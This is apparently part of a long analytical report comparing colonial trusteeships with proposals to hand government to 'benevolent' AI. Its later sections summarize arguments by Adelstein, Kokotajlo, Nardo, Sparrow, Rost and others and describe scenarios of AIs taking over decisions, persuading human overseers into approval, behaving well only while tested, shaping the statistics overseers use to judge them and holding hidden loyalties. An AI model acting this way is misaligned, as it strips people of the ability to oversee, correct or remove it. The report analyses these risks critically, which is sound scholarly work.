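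There are two reasons for caution about Somalia's deadline. First, Italy had lost a war and could not bargain, while a stronger trustee might have ignored the date. Second, the deadline made little difference to when independence came. Urbano, in *Italy, The United Nations and Somali Nationalism*, contrasts Somalia's scheduled independence with the national struggles in most African colonies, but TANU's campaign brought Tanganyika to independence only seventeen months after Somalia. Somalia's state later collapsed and Tanganyika's did not, although other causes intervened over those thirty years.

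### Phosphate and oil

Poor knowledge cannot explain Nauru's low royalties. The phosphate commissioners knew the market price, because they charged it to everyone except buyers in the three countries they worked for. The UN officials in East Timor had no use for cheap oil, and they won the Timorese a much larger share of the revenue than Indonesia had accepted. This contrast points to bad faith, or at least a conflict of interest. An Australian official could sincerely care about the Nauruans and still work for a government that wanted to buy their phosphate cheaply.

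Accountability may have contributed too. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, transitional administrations answer to the governments and institutions that give them their mandate and money, not to the people they serve. But when the UN negotiated over the oil in 2001, Timorese leaders already sat in the cabinet and independence was less than a year away, so an elected government would soon have scrutinized a bad deal. The Nauruans had no elected government that could negotiate for itself until 1968.

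Removing the profit motive did not prevent neglect. In Kosovo, the UN gained nothing by housing Roma families on contaminated land, yet some stayed there for years.

### Why the explanations overlap

Rulers who do not have to answer for their mistakes find out less about them. Officials in the Congo based demands on old counts of villages that had since shrunk, and the villagers could not force a recount. Rulers are also less likely to notice a mistake that profits them or their supporters, because people tend to believe what suits them. American officials declared thousands of Native landowners "competent" when settlers wanted to buy their land.

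Poor knowledge best explains why sincere people started some of the schemes. Bad faith or self-interest explains much of what happened in the Congo, on Nauru and to Native American land. Lack of accountability best explains why the harm continued after officials knew of it. The groundnut scheme and the Office du Niger both rested on poor knowledge, but Parliament could stop the groundnut scheme when the money ran out, while the Office du Niger's settlers could only run away.

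The better cases had different safeguards. Gezira's planners ran trials first and gave tenants a share of the cotton money. Somaliland had a deadline for independence, and in East Timor voters had chosen independence before the UN took over the government. The sleeping sickness teams examined people and recorded infections, so they had some evidence of whether they were succeeding. But even successful policies could be ended or criticized because they cost money. Ireland's soup kitchens worked but closed within months, and Temple was reprimanded for his famine relief in Bihar.

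### What made rulers change or leave

Rough as it is, a ranking by how often each pressure ended or reformed these trusteeships puts cost to the ruler first.

| Pressure, most frequent first | Helped to end a rule or scheme | Changed how rulers behaved | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the ruler | Iraq, Tanganyika, Namibia, the groundnut scheme | Southern India in 1877, for the worse | The Congo Free State and Nauru, where ruling paid |
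| Organized resistance | Tanganyika, the Belgian Congo, Namibia | Gezira, the Menominee reservation | French Cameroun |
| Outside publicity | The Congo Free State | Syria and South West Africa in 1925 | Samoa in 1928, the Marshall Islands |
| Rules adopted after a disaster | None | India's Famine Codes, the 1925 law on Osage headrights | Bengal in 1943 |

Resistance worked mostly by making rule expensive. Tanganyika's governor warned London that he could not hold the country by force, and South Africa left Namibia after a long war, sanctions and a loss of foreign loans. In French Cameroun resistance failed because France was willing to pay for a war. Saving money could also hurt the governed, as when Temple cut the ration.

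Publicity was rarely the only factor. Morel's campaign against Leopold succeeded as the rubber was running out, and in Samoa the League's published verdict helped the government against the petitioners. This ranking probably still overrates publicity, because abuses that nobody publicized left fewer records.

Rules adopted after a disaster did not end any trusteeship, but they may have saved the most lives. It is hard to say why the British adopted them, and Dreze finds the existing explanations of their new concern with famine "fragmented and speculative". The possible motives he lists are fear of unrest, the need for revenue, opinion in Britain, a sense of obligation for the damage colonial expansion had done, and real sympathy. Some of these again involve cost and publicity.

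It is also unclear how much credit the Codes deserve. Roy dates the lasting fall in India's death rate to around 1915 and emphasizes what the state had learned, including better statistics and monsoon forecasts. His *Famines in India* gives a significant part of the credit to uncoordinated improvements in water supply between about 1880 and 1930.

Courts rank below all of these because they often refused to act or acted too late. Their main contribution was to reinterpret old promises. The Nation's *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face* recounts that the International Court, in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, held that judges must read a treaty in light of the law at the time they interpret it. This let the judges read a right to independence into the "sacred trust" of 1919.

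## What the record implies for rule by benevolent AI

Some philosophers and AI researchers now argue that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, because the systems will be wiser and better behaved than any human government. They call this handoff. LessWrong's *Handoff* (2026), a reference page on a forum that hosts much of the debate, defines it as giving AIs a position of trust, decision-making power or both. No country has tried it, so the evidence is indirect.

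### Adelstein's case for handoff

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, defended handoff in June 2026 in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI. He expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. He sees no fixed limit to how compassionate or honest an AI could be, because engineers can build AIs with moral aims, whereas evolution had none. AIs could also solve problems too hard for people and respond to threats that develop too fast for any human government. He thinks Anthropic's model Claude is too incoherent to be president, but he would probably prefer its decisions to those of most presidents if it were coherent.

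Adelstein wants AIs that study moral philosophy and revise their values as they learn, rather than simply carry out present human values. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes, including the exploitation of foreigners, and he would find it suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. He doubts that advice from such AIs would be enough, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He compares giving people a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

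He sets six conditions that AIs should meet before people hand over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What Adelstein would look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Friendly behaviour even when the AI has an important chance to misbehave, or research into its internal workings that reveals its motives |
| Philosophical aptitude | Philosophers judge it better than the best humans, and it sometimes reaches moral views that people do not hold |
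| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to people before it takes over most decisions |
| Testing | Success at smaller tasks such as running a company, then a period in which people decide with its advice |

The philosophical condition is the hardest to check. A follow-up paper, *Can AI do philosophy?*, concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. A panel of philosophers could report that an AI argues better than they do, but they disagree with one another about the answers, so their praise would not show that its conclusions were true.

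Adelstein gives several replies to the objection that handoff would disenfranchise humanity. He expects most future minds to be conscious computer programs. If he is right, a government elected only by humans would exclude nearly everyone, and giving the programs a vote would lead to handoff democratically, since they would outnumber humans. He also suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He finds it plausible that voting matters only because it leads to good decisions, and points out that few people object to denying children the vote. Even if disenfranchisement is a real loss, he thinks the gain to other beings, who would outnumber humans by billions to one, would outweigh it.

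Nobody knows whether computer programs can be conscious, and even conscious ones might not vote freely. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader objected that states and companies can rewrite an AI's whole mind, so they could produce large numbers of voters who share their interests. Adelstein replied that AIs under a company's control would presumably not be virtuous, and that he supports handing off only to virtuous ones. The reader answered that a company could make its AI virtuous to win the handoff and then take control of the AI. Adelstein's conditions apply to an AI before the handoff, so they cannot rule this out unless somebody also prevents later changes to the AI.

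### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when AIs could do them serious harm and they rely on the AIs not to. They hand off decisions when AIs make the choices in practice, even if a person formally approves them. A programmer who lets an AI write code he cannot fully check has handed off trust. If he also accepts whatever design the AI proposes, he has handed off decisions too.

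Kokotajlo compares humans who hand decisions to AI with a child king who relies on a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. In one of his fictional examples, AIs negotiate a treaty and a human committee approves it without objecting, because the AI had persuaded the committee that each of its earlier objections was wrong. A law requiring human approval would change very little in that situation.

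An AI can also be trustworthy and still be a bad choice of ruler. Kokotajlo imagines a charity's board hiring a director who will never lie to it or disobey it, but whose values take the charity somewhere the board never intended. He sees reasons to hand off to AIs despite the risks, such as an arms race that people cannot stop by themselves, or a treaty between rivals who do not trust each other but would trust AIs to enforce it. He expects, though not confidently, that the people in charge of AI programmes will trust AIs too early, while it is still dangerous, and hand over decisions too late, when human involvement mostly causes delay.

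### Would AIs hand power back?

Cleo Nardo's *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) raises the possibility of handback, in which AIs return decision-making to people. They might conclude that the handoff was a mistake, for example because too few people had agreed to it. They might have taken power only for a limited purpose, such as defeating a hostile AI or preventing a coup, and achieved it. They might need greater abilities to go further, but be unable to guarantee that they would still behave well with those abilities. They might even find that their values were wrong and be honest enough to step down. Nardo thinks handback is likely enough that people should keep their own institutions in the meantime.

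A reader replied that the institutions could survive on paper while the people in them lost the ability to govern. In Nardo's account, people would mostly answer the AIs' questions and comment on their proposals. The reader argued that this uses judgement people acquired by doing such work themselves, but does not renew it. Their comments might still sound competent long after they had lost the ability to produce the plans themselves. If the AIs governed well, nobody would notice the loss, and keeping people in practice would look like a waste of money. Krook (2025) raises a similar worry in *When Autonomy Breaks*, where he imagines a well-meaning AI that places all of humanity under a conservatorship, a legal guardianship for adults who cannot manage their own affairs, after which people lose the capacity for critical thinking and decision-making.

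Bosnia supports this objection, because politicians there left painful compromises to the High Representative. Somalis got more practice at governing, since they ran every district for about four years before independence. If people want an AI to be able to return power to them, they will probably have to keep making some important decisions themselves, including some that the AI would make better.

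All of Nardo's reasons for handing power back also depend on what the AIs decide. Mill faced the same problem in his case for foreign despotism, and he relied on the rulers' sense of duty.

### Why benevolence might not be enough

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks the AIs' good intentions would not solve the problem. His *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) borrows a theory of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this theory, people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests, even if they never use it. Citizens can live freely under a government because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligent AI is assumed to be able to defeat any such attempt. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." He thinks the risk of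 superintelligence is a strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

Sparrow argues that an AI built never to want to harm people would still have the power to harm them, and that making its motives permanent might also make permanent a mistake about what people's interests are. Adelstein wants AIs that can revise their values, which avoids that danger. But this makes his proposal more vulnerable to Sparrow's main objection, because people would depend on the philosophical conclusions the AI reached as well as on its goodwill.

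One of Adelstein's readers suggested that most people already have almost no political power and might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent emperor than they do today. This may be true of daily life, but voters who can do very little individually can still remove a government together, while an emperor's subjects are free only as long as he allows it.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that "no one entity should be in charge", whether it is a government, a safety-conscious company or the AI itself. He is responding to a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AIs might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. Barak thinks this would make the AI a kind of parent, close to a benevolent dictator. In his view, the United States has lasted 250 years because of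 its checks and balances rather than the exceptional virtue of its presidents.

Barak admits that the technology tends to concentrate power, because more capable systems need ever larger data centres. He insists that people can still choose to spread power but says little about how. Adelstein proposes letting a plan go ahead only if AIs from several leading companies agree on it and investigators find no collusion. That would divide power among AIs, though a handful of companies would still control them all. American checks and balances did very little for Lone Wolf and the Kiowas, which also suggests a limit to Barak's argument.

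Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) comes closest to the law of trusts. Rost, who runs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, notes that a fiduciary's authority can be legitimate even if the people it serves did not choose it. But the fiduciary must act in their interest, and they must be able to assess its performance and revoke its authority. He doubts that people could do this with an AI far more capable than they are.

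Rost's example is a central bank. Legislators may know less economics than the bank's governor, but they can see the inflation rate, question the governor and eventually appoint someone else. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. With a vastly superior AI, Rost argues, all of them would fail together, because each depends on overseers who can judge its work. The AI could also shape the statistics they used to judge it. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus gave up his emergency powers after sixteen days, but he was no more capable than other Romans, who could have punished him if he had stayed.

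Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six requirements and finds deep failures in four. Better design might repair two of them, for example by having several AIs check one another and strictly limiting what they may decide. People also could not follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its power, and Rost thinks these two failures need new political theory. He acknowledges the objection that such a ruler was bound to fail requirements taken from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That is a fair answer, but Adelstein could still reject the requirements and say that only results matter. Somebody would then have to judge the results, and Rost's doubts about oversight apply to that person too.

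### Karen Hao on AI companies as empires

The journalist Karen Hao compares the companies that build AI to empires in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, she says each company claims to be morally better than its rivals and therefore entitled to win, as the British claimed to be better than the Dutch. She also compares the companies' promises to benefit everyone to the empires' civilizing mission. Her historical model is the East India Company, which turned trade into political power with the British state's support.

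Part of Hao's evidence comes from Kenya, where an outsourcing firm paid workers about $2 an hour to read and classify violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could filter it out of its products. Some of the workers suffered serious psychological harm. By Hao's account, OpenAI replied that such work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. The rulers she has in mind are the people who run AI companies. She told Scientific American, in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that she does not believe AI will develop agency.

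Barak does not mention Hao, but he tells critics with similar fears that people who refuse to engage with AI or acknowledge its capabilities lose influence over how it develops. This advice about political tactics does not answer her evidence about workers. A better reply to Hao is that AI companies do not govern countries, that their customers can leave, and that their products may help people. Her summary also leaves out that the East India Company conquered Bengal with an army. Her comparison works best on the narrower point that a company's promise to benefit humanity does not show that it treated a particular worker fairly. Leopold's officials also defended forced labour by appealing to a larger mission.

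### Who certifies, who can complain and who can end the rule

Of these writers, only Hao bases her argument on colonial empires. Sparrow compares people under AI to pets and slaves, and Krook compares them to adults under guardianship. Rost draws on central banks and Roman dictators. Adelstein's comparisons include elected representatives and future generations. None of them compares Adelstein's conditions with Mill's, so the parallels that follow are this report's inferences from colonial history.

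| | Mill's legitimate despot | Adelstein's AIs | Colonial practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies that the conditions are met | The ruling nation | Governments or companies, with help from philosophers and researchers; he names no final judge | Usually the ruler |
| Who can complain | The governed, as advisers at a later stage; critics in Parliament | He sets out no procedure | The governed, mostly to the ruler or to bodies that could only advise |
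| Who can end the rule | The ruler, when the people are ready | People, through a legal process, if handoff comes early | Usually the ruler, when staying cost too much |
| Planned end | Self-government | None required | Seldom a date |

Mill sets conditions for both the people and their ruler, and he requires the ruler to teach the people to govern without him. Adelstein's six conditions concern only the ruler, and his AIs have no duty to prepare people to govern themselves. Adelstein therefore drops the promise to leave, which was the last premise of the argument for trusteeship. He does want an early handoff of control to be reversible through something like a constitutional convention. In a podcast, he and Forethought also discussed whether people should "tie ourselves to the mast" and give up the option of reversing it. Even a legal right to take back control would need someone to enforce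 it. South Africa, for example, stayed in Namibia for more than twenty years after the UN ended its mandate.

Unlike most colonial subjects, people could examine an AI ruler before it took power. But the examiners might be only a company's directors or a single government, leaving everyone else in the position of Africans when European governments discussed their future at the Berlin Conference. The examiners might also want a particular answer, as Britain did about Iraq. A company afraid of losing a race to its competitors would have a similar reason to declare its AI safe.

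The record gives good support to Adelstein's demand for testing. Gezira's planners ran trials first, and the groundnut planners did not. But Richard Temple would have passed a test based on his work in Bihar, three years before he cut the relief wage in Madras. An AI might also behave well because it was being tested, a danger Rost discusses. Its success at running a company would be very weak evidence of how it would act once nobody could dismiss it.

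Colonial rulers failed through bad faith, poor knowledge and lack of accountability. Adelstein's conditions deal mainly with the first two. Accountability is how people discover that a ruler is less good or wise than they thought. A good and wise AI might not need to be held to account, but people would need accountability most if they had certified the wrong AI.

Cost and resistance did most to end colonial trusteeships, but they might have no effect on an AI. Tenants at Gezira could refuse to sow cotton, and settlers on the Niger could run away. *Liberty by Design* points out that governments, companies and armies still fail if enough people stop working for them, and that automation would end this dependence. If AIs ran the farms, factories and police, the people they ruled could strike indefinitely without making that rule more expensive.

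Under Adelstein's compromise over the solar system, people would live on something like a reservation. That precedent is also awkward, because a treaty did not stop Congress from taking the land of the Kiowas and Comanches.

The record also supports Adelstein's best reply, that human control is hardly a safe default. Almost everyone who did harm in these cases was human, and parliaments, courts and voters often let the harm continue. But many of those responsible, such as the reformers who supported allotment, thought they had outgrown the moral errors of the past. People deciding whether an AI was morally superior could make the same mistake about themselves.

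### Two limits of the colonial comparison

Colonial claims that a people could not govern itself were largely false, but an AI's judgement might really be better than ours. The colonial record cannot rule this out. It only shows that people with power have often claimed superior judgement without good evidence, which is a reason to demand better evidence for an AI. Real expertise also has limits, as colonial doctors showed when they injected healthy people with Lomidine.

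An AI also need not share a colonizer's motive to extract, which caused much of the harm in the Congo and on Nauru. It would have no shareholders or settlers unless people gave it some, and it might want nothing that people own. But its makers could have that motive. *How to Make the Future Better* cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that AIs could be loyal to one leader or have loyalties that nobody can detect. Rulers without a profit motive can also neglect people, as the UN did with the Roma families in Kosovo. An AI that wanted nothing for itself might still conclude that the land and energy people use would do more good elsewhere. Adelstein wants his AIs to follow moral arguments even when most people reject the conclusion.
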